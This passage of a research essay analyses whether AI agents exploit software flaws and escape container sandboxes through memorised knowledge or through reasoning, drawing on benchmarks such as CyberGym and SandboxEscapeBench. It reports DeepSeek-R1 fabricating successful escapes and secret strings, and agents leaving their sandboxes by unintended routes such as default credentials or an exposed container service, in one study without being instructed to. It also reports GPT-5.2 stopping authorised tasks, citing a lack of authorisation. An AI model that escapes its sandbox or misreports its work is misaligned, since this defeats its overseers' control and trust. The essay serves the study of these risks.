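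Attackers often move much faster than defenders. Rapid7 measured an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, with 71% of exploitation starting in the first week. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, for the 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. The figures are compatible because Rapid7 covered a small set of serious flaws, while Garrity included flaws of any age.

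Some attacks begin before disclosure. Garrity found evidence of exploitation on or before the publication date for 23.43% of the flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning attacks typically began a week before the patch came out. The first reported attempts to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after its disclosure in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). No model could have learned about such a flaw from published reports in time for the first attacks.

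Looking up information can fill much of this gap. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The agents had no internet access, but the researchers gave them the public advisory, the software before and after the patch, and a comparison of the two versions. Mythos Preview built its eight working exploits from this material at an average cost of about $2,000 each. It didn't need to remember the flaws, although it surely drew on general knowledge of Windows and of how such attacks work. Remembering a specific exploit would mainly save time and money for an agent with the same material, but it could help more in a sandbox where the agent has no reference material.

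These surveys mostly describe ordinary company systems, and AI sandboxes may be better or worse maintained. Developers can rebuild a container with updated software in minutes, but they often hold components at specific versions so that their programs keep working.

The software around agents is also changing quickly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 2,076 flaws disclosed in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 of them were disclosed in 2026, and half of those were in programs that coordinate agents. The training data of a model with an August 2025 cutoff, such as Claude Opus 4.6, would include almost nothing about the 2026 disclosures, so the model would have to look them up.

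### Why knowledge of misconfigurations lasts

Updates do not usually fix an unsafe setting that an administrator chose. A container with full access to its host still has that access after every component is updated. The attacker has no vulnerable version range to remember, and the attack often uses a feature as its maker intended, so it rarely has to match a particular build or risk a crash.

In the invented example, an attack through an unsafe setting largely avoids four conditions: the version, the patch, the fit with the build and the crash. Suppose the component is present and reachable 60% of the time, the unsafe setting is present 10% of the time, and defences fail to stop the attack 80% of the time. The chance of success is then 4.8% on both systems. On the patched system, that is about 20 times the remembered exploit's chance.

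Knowledge of a misconfiguration can still become useless on a particular system if an administrator corrects the setting or the software's maker removes the dangerous option. But what a model learned about the danger of giving a container control of its host remains true for years and applies to any system where someone has done so. The agent then only has to check for the setting. Automated scanners can miss misconfigurations, according to Synack's report, so unsafe settings may remain on systems that are otherwise well patched.

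Attackers use this kind of knowledge against companies too. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that abuse badly configured templates in Microsoft's system for issuing digital certificates. The groups use these templates to create administrator accounts that keep working after the company changes its passwords.

*FORGE* offers indirect evidence that general lessons transfer well. Its agents kept notes on their mistakes. When they attacked a type of flaw they had seen before, they avoided 95.5% of the dead ends recorded for that type. When they built an application around a familiar package, they avoided only 48.0% of the recorded building mistakes. But attacking and building are different tasks, and Shaikh did not test the agents without their notes, so they might have avoided many of these mistakes anyway. The agents also retrieved this knowledge from their notes, which concerned flaws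 in code more than unsafe settings.

Knowledge of misconfigurations is closer to general skill than to memory of a particular exploit. A model can apply it to a company's private tools, which it may never have seen, if they use familiar kinds of permissions and passwords.

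## How do experiments separate recall from reasoning, and what do they find?

A successful attack on a published flaw looks much the same whether the agent remembered the flaw or worked it out from the code. Training the model with and without that memory usually costs too much, so researchers vary something cheaper, such as what the prompt tells the agent, when the flaw became public or how the code looks, and infer from the results how much memory contributed. But each of these changes also affects something besides memory, which makes that inference harder.

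### Giving or withholding a description

In an early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when its prompt included the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. GPT-4 evidently could not attack most of these vulnerabilities from memory alone.

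The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that the agent could have found public exploits for these flaws. Its tools included web search, according to the review of earlier work in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agent could therefore have used a flaw's description to search for a finished exploit, which would require neither memory nor much reasoning. If so, the 80-point gap mostly reflects how much easier it is to look up a flaw when you know what to search for.

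A later paper by the same four researchers and several others, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), partly answers him. It used 14 web vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. All 14 had CVE numbers, so "zero-day" here means only that nobody told the agent about the flaw. The earlier agent served as a baseline, with five attempts at each flaw. By the ratios in the paper, it exploited about three of the 14 without a description and about 11 with one. The researchers report checking that a new team of agents did not search for the flaws online, but this check may not have covered the earlier agent. The prompt with the description also named the vulnerable parts of each website, which makes the attack easier still.

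Without any description, the new team did better than the single agent. A planning agent explored the website, a manager chose which specialists to use, and each specialist tried one kind of attack. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. Better organisation therefore closed more than a third of the gap between the single agent's results with and without the description. Some of the single agent's apparent lack of knowledge was poor exploration.

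Each specialist also had about five or six general documents on its type of attack. Removing the documents cut the success rate of single attempts by a factor of 2.1, so retrieved knowledge helped even when it did not mention the target. But when Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with o3, the team of agents did slightly worse, and in 30% of attempts it copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website. A model could misuse a remembered exploit in the same way.

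Two of the team's failures suggest where specific memory would be most useful. Both attacks had to use a particular address that was hard or impossible to find by browsing the website. Reasoning is little help in guessing an arbitrary address, but an agent that had memorised a detailed advisory might know it.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent designs, all running GPT-4o, on 40 critical web application flaws that became public in May and June 2024. Every agent received a list of eight acceptable outcomes, such as reading the website's files or gaining an administrator's privileges. In the "one-day" setting, it also received the public description of the flaw. The best success rates were 13% without the description and 25% with it, although the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with the description. OpenAI gives October 2023 as this model's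 knowledge cutoff, so it should not have remembered these flaws in either setting. The comparison therefore measures how much a description helps a model that has no memory of the flaw.

One of the designs, AutoGPT, did better without the description because it found easier flaws than the ones described. In one payroll program, it got in through the login form, while the described flaw was on another page. A description can direct an agent to a harder target than it would have found by itself, and a memory of a famous flaw could do the same.

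*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which developers of many leading models now use, varies the information in finer steps. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, including curl and OpenSSL. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes them crash. The agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw, which is easier than writing a full exploit. It succeeds if the input crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

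| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code from before the patch |
| 1 | The code and a text description of the flaw |
| 2 | The above and a record of where the program crashes |
| 3 | The above, the patch and the repaired code |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and it did better still with the material from levels 2 and 3. Marchand and colleagues ran a related experiment with hints on their container escapes.

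These experiments change what the agent reads and leave the model's memory as it was. Using *D* for a description in the prompt, they estimate

$$P(\text{success} \mid D) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no } D)$$

while the aid from memory, *M*, when nobody describes the flaw, is

$$P(\text{success} \mid M, \text{no } D) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no } M, \text{no } D)$$

The first difference can be much larger than the second. A description is accurate and already in view, whereas a model relying on memory has to recall the flaw without a cue and may get the details wrong. The agent also learns from a description that the flaw is present in this particular program, which it can't learn from memory.

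But a model can also remember more than a description contains. Many CVE entries describe a flaw in a sentence or two, while a model's training data may include a working exploit and discussions of how to adapt it. If the flaw became public before the training cutoff, an agent that recognises the program might also recall the flaw without the description. Some of its successes in that condition would then come from memory, and the gap between the two conditions would shrink.

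### Flaws from before and after the cutoff

Another approach compares a model's performance on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. If memory of published reports matters, the model should do better on the earlier flaws. Wang and colleagues made this comparison at level 1 for four models.

| Model | Flaws from before its cutoff | Flaws from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
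| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect. They compared each model with itself, which avoids one common error, but the groups of newer flaws are too small to support a strong conclusion. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 42% lower on newer flaws, yet even that could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its advantage on older flaws runs from about minus 1 to plus 7 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the interval is about minus 9 to plus 5. An advantage of 5 points would be large relative to a success rate of 12%.

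Combining the models' results helps only a little. If all four had succeeded on the newer flaws at the same rate as on the older ones, they would have recorded 36 or 37 successes. They recorded 32, and GPT-4.1 accounts for the whole shortfall. The models also attempted many of the same flaws, so their results are not independent. The data are consistent with memory having no effect or producing a fair share of the successes on older flaws.

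The two groups may not have been equally hard either. The researchers took 1,368 flaws from an existing collection that ended in July 2024 and gathered the 139 more recent ones themselves. GPT-4.1's newer group of 142 flaws must be nearly the same as this second batch. Success depended heavily on the length of the input that triggers the flaw. Agents did best when the known input was under 10 bytes and succeeded only about 10% of the time when it was over 100. A difference in input length between the groups could therefore hide a benefit from memory, if the newer flaws had more short inputs, or create the appearance of one, if they had more long inputs. A better comparison would match older and newer flaws on input length, project and type.

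CyberGym's results for GPT-4.1 can also be split by both date and description. At level 0, the model reproduced five of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5%, the same as its overall rate. If it attempted every flaw at level 0, its rate on the older ones was also about 3.5%.

| GPT-4.1 | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Without a description | About 3.5% | 3.5% (5 of 142) |
| With a description | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |

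GPT-4.1 did better on older flaws only when the agent was given a description of the flaw, although memory of a flaw should help most when there is no description. The description may have prompted the model to recall something it otherwise would not have. But chance is at least as good an explanation, since one cell had only five successes and another had eight.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a benchmark of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Real attackers had exploited all 405 contracts in the benchmark, and ten models together exploited 207 of them (51.1%). To reduce the effect of contamination, Anthropic looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025. Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, together exploited 19 of these (55.9%).

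Those percentages come from different sets of models, and the 405 contracts include the 34 newer ones. The ten models must have exploited at least the same 19 newer contracts, which leaves at most 188 successes among the other 371. So the ten models together succeeded on at most 50.7% of the older contracts and at least 55.9% of the newer ones. If memory alone explained their success, the older contracts would have the higher rate. But the newer contracts may have been easier. In simulation, the exploits were worth about $2.7 million each on average across all 405 contracts, compared with about $240,000 for the newer ones, though the amount of money in a contract may not indicate much about how hard it is to attack.

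*Teams of LLM Agents* tested agents only on security flaws reported after GPT-4's cutoff. It shows that agents can exploit some flaws without remembering any report of them. Because it has no comparison group of older flaws, it can't measure how much remembering a report would have helped.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, studied detection instead of exploitation. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, using older flaws for training and newer ones for testing. This kept the test answers out of their own training data, but Qwen3-4B's original training data could have included them. They therefore built an extra test from CVEs patched after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the comparison, and they report that their model generalised well to these flaws.

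Li and colleagues' scoring offers some protection against recall. The model had to find the flaw in the vulnerable code and also recognise that the patched version no longer had it. A model that only remembers that a function once had a flaw would tend to flag both versions and fail, as many of the models that Huang and colleagues tested did. On the main test, Li and colleagues' model got 22.6% of these pairs right in a single attempt, about three times the rate of the model they started from. They also removed comments from the code, because comments sometimes contain CVE numbers. They sensibly used the patch date as the dividing line, since a fix is often public before the report that explains it.

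### Why equal scores do not settle the matter

Suppose a larger study found exactly equal scores on either side of the cutoff. Memory could still matter, for several reasons.

A model remembers only some of what came before its cutoff. Suppose it has useful memories of 10% of the older flaws, and each memory raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points. Its average advantage across all the older flaws is then only 3 points. Reliably detecting a difference this small would require more than a thousand newer flaws, but CyberGym had between 88 and 142 per model, so it could miss the benefit of these memories.

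A model is also less likely to remember CyberGym's flaws than famous ones, because an automated service found them, developers fixed them, and in many cases few people wrote about them. A study of famous flaws might show a large drop at the cutoff, but equally famous flaws from after the cutoff would be hard to find.

Testing a model on flaws reported after its cutoff rules out only memory of the reports. The median CyberGym project has about 387,000 lines of code, most of which was probably public long before the newest flaws were reported. A model can therefore remember how the project is organised and how similar flaws work. In the study of disguised repositories, this kind of familiarity saved agents a lot of searching. Comparing results before and after the cutoff can't detect this benefit, because the model has it in both cases.

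Finally, a description of the flaw can hide the effect of memory by supplying the same facts. An agent that has just read which function contains the flaw gains little from remembering it. The CyberGym comparison for all four models used level 1, where every agent received one of these descriptions.

### New flaws that the agents found

Agents in CyberGym also found flaws that no model could have read about. While trying to reproduce a known flaw, they sometimes triggered a different one. Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed a program even after its patch. When they tried these on the latest versions, 35 still caused crashes, which they traced to nine distinct zero-days. The inputs also showed that 18 patches had not fully fixed the original flaw.

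The researchers then gave agents only the source code of 431 projects and asked them to look for flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both found. Together they found 25 different zero-days, which brought the total to 34 with the earlier nine.

The agents can't have recalled published reports of these flaws, because there were none. They may still have remembered the code. The first nine flaws had been present for at least 969 days on average, so the models had probably trained on some of the faulty programs without any sign that the code was faulty. They may also have drawn on published accounts of similar flaws, since CyberGym covers memory-handling errors, which people have written about for decades. The result therefore doesn't show how much the agents relied on general knowledge. It also concerns crashes, whereas newer benchmarks such as ExploitGym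 require complete exploits.

The incomplete patches show how an agent can go wrong by relying on memory. A model that remembers a flaw and its fix would reasonably conclude that a version with the fix was safe. In these 18 cases it would have been wrong, and an agent could have discovered the error by testing the program.

### More reasoning with the same memory

Researchers can also vary how much a model reasons while holding its memory constant. Wang and colleagues ran four models on 300 CyberGym tasks, with and without extended reasoning before each action. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, and so had memorised the same material. GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0% with extended reasoning. The gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B were modest.

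For GPT-5, nearly two-thirds of the successes at the higher setting depended on extra reasoning. Memory may still have contributed to them, because a model that reasons for longer has more chances to recall something relevant and can check a vague memory against the code. But memory alone was not enough, since the same memory had been available at the lower setting.

CyberGym scores have risen a great deal since the benchmark launched in June 2025, when the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of the flaws at level 1. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. In *Ranked First on CyberGym*, TrendAI, which sells security software, claims 97% for a system that combines several models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6. It says this is more than 12 points ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and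 Claude Mythos 5.

| CyberGym, level 1 | Success rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning, 2025, on 300 tasks | 22.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 83.1% | depthfirst |
| TrendAI's multi-model system, 2026 | 97% | TrendAI |

These scores are not directly comparable. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained for security work, notes that developers of closed models report their own CyberGym scores, while it ran the open models in one common harness. A better harness can raise a model's score substantially. If TrendAI's claim is right, a well-designed system using an older model scored higher than other developers' systems using newer ones, and more recent training data can't explain that result.

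It is hard to tell how much of the increase since 2025 comes from skill and how much from memory. CyberGym's flaws were all public by April 2025, and the benchmark appeared two months later. Claude Opus 4.6 has an August 2025 cutoff, so it and any newer model may have trained on the patches, the inputs that trigger the flaws and discussions of the benchmark. Nobody can repeat the original cutoff comparison on the same tasks with these models, because all the flaws became public before their cutoffs.

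Scores near the top are also hard to interpret because, as depthfirst found, some apparent failures came from the harness or from mismatches between the description, the patch and the expected crash. The company argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. It recommends tests in which agents have to find the flaw themselves, such as *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which has 920 tasks from 139 projects and covers finding, triggering and patching flaws. Such tests would need new flaws added regularly to remain useful for studying memory.

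### Changing the code so that recall fails

A more direct approach is to disguise a program that the model may remember and measure how much worse the agent does. The study of disguised repositories did this and found a larger and clearer drop in success rates than any in CyberGym's cutoff comparison, perhaps because the disguise also removes the advantage of knowing the project. But the tasks were ordinary bug fixes from an unusually well-known benchmark.

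Renaming the functions in a program's source code may stop an agent from recognising the program, but a remembered exploit will often still work because renaming doesn't change how the program behaves. An agent that recognises the program anyway, or tries famous exploits one after another, would still benefit from its memory. To make the exploit fail, the experimenters would have to change something it depends on, such as the address of a web page or the position of data in the program's memory. The agent could then still use its general understanding of the flaw but would have to adapt the attack. Running both versions would separate the benefit of recognising a flaw from the benefit of having a finished exploit.

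Experimenters would also have to disguise some programs the model has never seen, as the repository study did, to check whether the disguise itself makes the task harder.

Experimenters can also place new flaws in familiar software. *ZeroDayBench* tests whether agents can find and patch 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks on their own. A low score on new flaws does not by itself show that memory would have helped, since the flaws may be difficult. To test whether memory helps, the same agents would also have to attempt published flaws of similar difficulty in the same projects.

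A new flaw can also closely resemble an old one. If an experimenter copies a known mistake from one program into another, the agent can't recall a report about the second program, but it can recognise the mistake. Recognising it might reflect memory or skill, depending on how similar the two pieces of code are. Detailed results would have to include that similarity as well as the number of flaws the agent solved.

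### Comparing types of flaw

Chen and colleagues, mainly at Cisco, suggest that memory may help more with some types of flaw than others. They asked 17 models to write exploits for 68 published CVEs. Of these, 22 allowed path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program should expose. The other 46 allowed remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine.

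In an additional experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on exploits for about 4,500 other CVEs. Its score for remote code execution rose from 6.58 to 9.38 out of 26, but its score for path traversal fell from 13.53 to 10.18. In a footnote, they suggest the results may have differed because path traversal often involves simple patterns that a model can memorise, while remote code execution requires longer reasoning and often combines several steps.

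That could be true, but the experiment does not test it. The fine-tuning data included 234 path-traversal flaws, the third most common type, so the model had plenty of new patterns to memorise. If path traversal requires memorised patterns, we might have expected the model's score on it to rise. Perhaps the training disturbed patterns the model already knew, or perhaps the model had less room to improve on path traversal because its original score there was twice as high. The categories are also not quite parallel, since remote code execution is something an attacker achieves, and a path-traversal flaw is sometimes a step towards it.

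The scoring is also a problem because nobody ran the exploits. GPT-5.2 compared each one with a published exploit for the same flaw and awarded points for accuracy, clarity, safety and other qualities. A model that had memorised the published exploit would match it very well even without understanding the attack, and a different exploit that worked might lose points. GPT-5 scored 4.10 for remote code execution, below the untrained Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the scores reflect something besides skill at writing exploits.

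The study also varied how much information the models received about each flaw. The first level gave only the text description, and the second added the CVE number. If models recall exploits by CVE number, adding it should help noticeably. But Chen and colleagues single out the third level, which added details from the US government's vulnerability database, as the one that brought substantial improvements. This is only weak evidence against recall by number, because the description probably already identified the flaw.

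Their idea about flaw types would be fairly easy to test by comparing flaws published before and after the cutoff. If path traversal depends more on memory, success should fall more sharply after the cutoff for path-traversal flaws than for flaws that allow remote code execution. The researchers would have to run the exploits to see which ones work and would need far more than 22 path-traversal flaws.

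## Can models break out of containers through known weaknesses?

In most of the experiments so far, agents attacked software unrelated to their own sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench is a more direct test of escape because the agent attacks the container it is working in. Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and UK AISI, presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists it among only six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks. Others in the group test different behavior, such as RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write risky code.

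### The 18 tasks

Of the 18 tasks, four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers; eight concern the runtime, which starts and confines each container; and six concern the kernel. Eight of the 18 weaknesses are misconfigurations, such as an excessive permission or access to the program that controls all the containers. The other ten are software flaws with CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024. Each container runs inside a virtual machine that has no known vulnerabilities.

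A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional who knew about container escapes and could look things up online would need. Two other experts rated the tasks independently. The three ratings for a task never differed by more than two levels, but each pair of experts gave the same rating on only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

In most tasks, the agents had administrator rights inside the container. The researchers told the agents that they were in a container and should try to escape, and where to find the secret string, but not which weakness was present. The agents had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, though many attempts cost only about a dollar.

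### First results

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the best of the nine models in the first round.

| Level | Tasks | Expert's estimated time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 0% (14% in the full results) |

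The paper's main text and UK AISI's summary both report no successes at levels 4 and 5, but the full results show that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts at one level 5 task. It probably did so by using a different flaw from the intended one, since the researchers describe it doing that on this task.

The paper also gives two overall scores for Opus 4.5, a success rate of 0.49 and success on 56% of samples. In the full results, Opus 4.5 escaped in 44 of 90 planned attempts (49%) and solved ten of the 18 tasks at least once (56%), so "samples" seems to be a slip for "tasks". The results table gives 52% for success per attempt because it leaves out six attempts, probably ones that errors interrupted. A later model's share of tasks solved at least once should be compared with the 56%, and its success rate per attempt with the 49%.

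The type of weakness mattered more than the difficulty levels suggest. In the full results, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 together succeeded in 77 of the 78 counted attempts on the eight misconfigurations and 11 of the 95 on the ten software flaws with CVE numbers. The misconfigurations were rated easier on average, but the gap remains within level 3, where the two models succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on misconfigurations and 9 of 48 on software flaws.

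All ten flaws had been public for more than a year before either model's release, and all had published exploits. The models had therefore probably trained on descriptions of all ten, and on exploit code for at least some. If they had, that training was rarely enough for them to break out of a container.

Nine of the 11 successes involved Dirty Pipe, a 2022 kernel vulnerability. (Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported that no model solved the kernel-level exploits, but GPT-5 succeeded with this one in all five attempts.) Neither model solved the task built around Dirty COW, an older kernel flaw that the expert gave the same rating. Dirty COW is just as notorious, so fame can't explain the difference. It may be harder to exploit reliably because it is a race condition, meaning the attack works only if two operations happen at just the right moments.

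### Memory and observation in one escape

The paper prints part of a successful run by Opus 4.5 on a level 3 misconfiguration. The agent first checked for a more common weakness and tried to open the host's disk directly, but neither worked. It then went through the container's permissions one by one and found one that lets a program read files regardless of the usual restrictions. In a comment in its code, it connected this permission with "shocker", an exploit from 2014. Its first version of the attack failed, but it worked out why, corrected the code and read the secret string. The run took 47 tool calls.

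The agent could not have worked out the name of a 2014 exploit from its permissions, so it must have remembered the name, unless it looked it up in a part of the run that the paper leaves out. But the memory became useful only after the agent inspected its permissions, and the agent still had to fix the attack when it failed.

DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts. In one, it described a plausible escape that used several real features of containers, said it had read the file, and submitted a secret string it had made up. The benchmark requires the exact string, so these claims received no credit.

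A model can also fail because it stops trying, even if it knows about the flaw. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-5, although it is unlikely to have known less about flaws this old. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before using up its tokens. It often said it could not continue without authorisation, or that the task was impossible. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they could not check this.

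### Newer models and larger budgets

In the first round, success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. The researchers later tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. The table sorts the full results by type of weakness.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Eight misconfigurations | Ten flaws with CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
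| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 |

Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once and escaped in 84% of its attempts. Almost all the improvement over earlier models was on tasks involving software flaws, because those models already had nearly perfect scores on the misconfigurations.

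More recent training data probably doesn't explain the newer models' better results, since material about the same flaws could have been in the earlier models' training data. Mythos Preview probably didn't train on the benchmark's solutions either, because Anthropic announced the model only two weeks after UK AISI announced SandboxEscapeBench on 23 March 2026. The newer models probably made better use of much the same published material, and they had far more tokens to work with. They may also have memorised that material in more detail, as we would expect from the studies of memorisation and model size. The results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

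Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 and 30% at level 4. No other model solved either of the level 4 tasks. Both tasks depend on something the researchers had set up on the host, a scheduled job in one case and a small web service with its own flaw in the other, so the agent could not have learned about either from its training data. The level 5 tasks depend more on flaws in the software itself that have published exploits. This could mean that memory helps more when the whole attack is public than when part of it depends on the particular host, but with only ten attempts per model at level 4, the difference may have other causes.

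The sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts and in about half to two-thirds of the other new models' failures. The agents had usually broken it with a destructive exploit, often early in the attempt. The researchers counted these attempts as failures, and they warn that the crashes may hide what the models could do on the harder tasks.

### What naming the weakness adds

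In a separate experiment, Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that revealed the type of weakness in the container or its CVE number, and compared their success with and without it at different token budgets. Below about 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models escape much sooner. The researchers conclude that finding the weakness is a major obstacle early in an attempt. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks and let it use far fewer tokens, while GPT-5's success rate was about the same as without the hint.

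The researchers suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about the container while searching for the weakness, and that the hint may have made it stop exploring too early. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 usually found the weakness by itself if it had enough time, but then could not make the exploit work. This would fit Koyalwar's audit of agents attacking websites, where most of the failed agents had chosen the right weakness. The hint helped Opus 4.5 a lot, so without it the model must have overlooked or abandoned the right weakness in some attempts. The experiment covered only two models with small samples, so the difference between them may be smaller than it looks.

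A model that recalls the weakness unaided should get some of the same benefit. It would save time in a short attempt and, if it resembles Opus 4.5, might succeed more often in a long one. Speed could matter a good deal in a real system, because a longer search gives defenders more chances to notice the agent.

But without the hint, the agent can't know from memory alone which weakness is present, so it has to choose among many. A survey that the researchers cite lists more than 200 across container software. The agent could narrow them down by checking the kernel version and its own permissions, as Opus 4.5 did, but these checks are part of the search that the hint made unnecessary.

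Remembering a whole exploit for the right build would give a model more than a hint. It would be more like having a complete working solution, which the researchers supplied in one version of the test to confirm that every task was solvable.

Like the experiments with CVE descriptions, this one didn't change what the models remembered, so it doesn't measure how much memory helps overall. The hint mainly indicated which part of their knowledge the agents should use.

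### Escape routes that nobody planned

Two of the benchmark's four unintended escape routes used the network connection between the container and the virtual machine. Vagrant, the program that created the virtual machines, comes with publicly documented default credentials, and the researchers had not replaced them. One agent tried a short list of common usernames and passwords until the default pair worked.

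Another agent logged in with Vagrant's default private key, which is too long to guess. In its written reasoning, the agent recalled that the key was public and where to download it. This is the clearest case in the benchmark of memorised knowledge helping an agent attack its own environment. The agent had internet access, so it could download the key without having memorised it. Without that access, it would have had to reproduce the key exactly from memory or find another way out.

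The key also belonged to the software the researchers used to run the test and was unrelated to the weakness they had planted. When people decide what an agent might know about its sandbox, they can easily overlook that it may know about the software that runs the test.

The other two routes relied on old kernels that had flaws besides the one being tested. In one task, the agent ignored a difficult flaw in the kernel's handling of network traffic and used an easier one in the same version. In another, Opus 4.5 checked the kernel version, recognised that Dirty COW should work and used it to take control of its container. It then escaped using a powerful permission the container already had. It took this route even though a ready-made exploit for the intended flaw was in a directory it could read.

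Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW successfully in the unintended escape, but it failed all five attempts at the task designed around that flaw. The extra permission it had in the unintended escape may explain the difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also failed the designed task every time, even with 100 million tokens.

The researchers closed each route after they found it. UK AISI observes that such gaps can appear even when container designers are thinking about security.

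OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a similar surprise during a hacking exercise. The agent, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training, had to attack software in another container, but a bug kept that container from starting. The agent scanned the network for it and found that a misconfiguration had left the host's container-control service open. It used the service to list the containers and briefly tried to repair the broken one. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container that printed the exercise's secret string, and read the string from the logs.

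The attack was probably well within the model's abilities, even though the finished o1-preview, which OpenAI considered about as capable, solved none of the college-level hacking challenges in 12 attempts at each. The model did not need a software flaw, because it used the control service for its normal purpose. The service is widely documented, so the model needed only to be generally familiar with such programs and to discover that this one was open. OpenAI says its security did not depend on this isolation, and calls the behaviour benign. OpenAI reports separately that it did not see the same kind of behaviour from the later o1 model on cybersecurity tasks.

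### Recall, download and instruction

SandboxEscapeBench measures what agents can do in favourable conditions. The researchers deliberately made each container vulnerable, told the agents to escape, and presented the task as authorised security work. Nobody monitored the agents or tried to stop them. An agent doing ordinary work would not be told to escape and might never look for a way out.

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested whether models would escape without being told to. They gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help complete the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios were designed to encourage escape, so the rate in normal use could be much lower, but agents will evidently sometimes use a gap in a sandbox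 without being told to.

SandboxEscapeBench's most serious limitation for the question of memory is that its agents had internet access. An agent that remembered where an exploit was published could download it, as one did with the private key, and get the same score as if it had written the exploit from memory. The published success rates therefore mix memorised and retrieved knowledge in unknown proportions. The researchers kept a full record of every run, so they could count the escapes that involved a download. Repeating the tasks offline would be better, because it would show how many of those escapes depended on internet access.

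The newest weakness in the benchmark dates from 2024, so the benchmark can't be used to compare a current model's success on weaknesses from before and after its training cutoff. If the researchers added newer weaknesses, Claude Mythos Preview would be a good model to test, because it escaped so often that even a moderate drop in its success rate would be easy to detect.

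## What do models draw on when they exploit flaws nobody has published?

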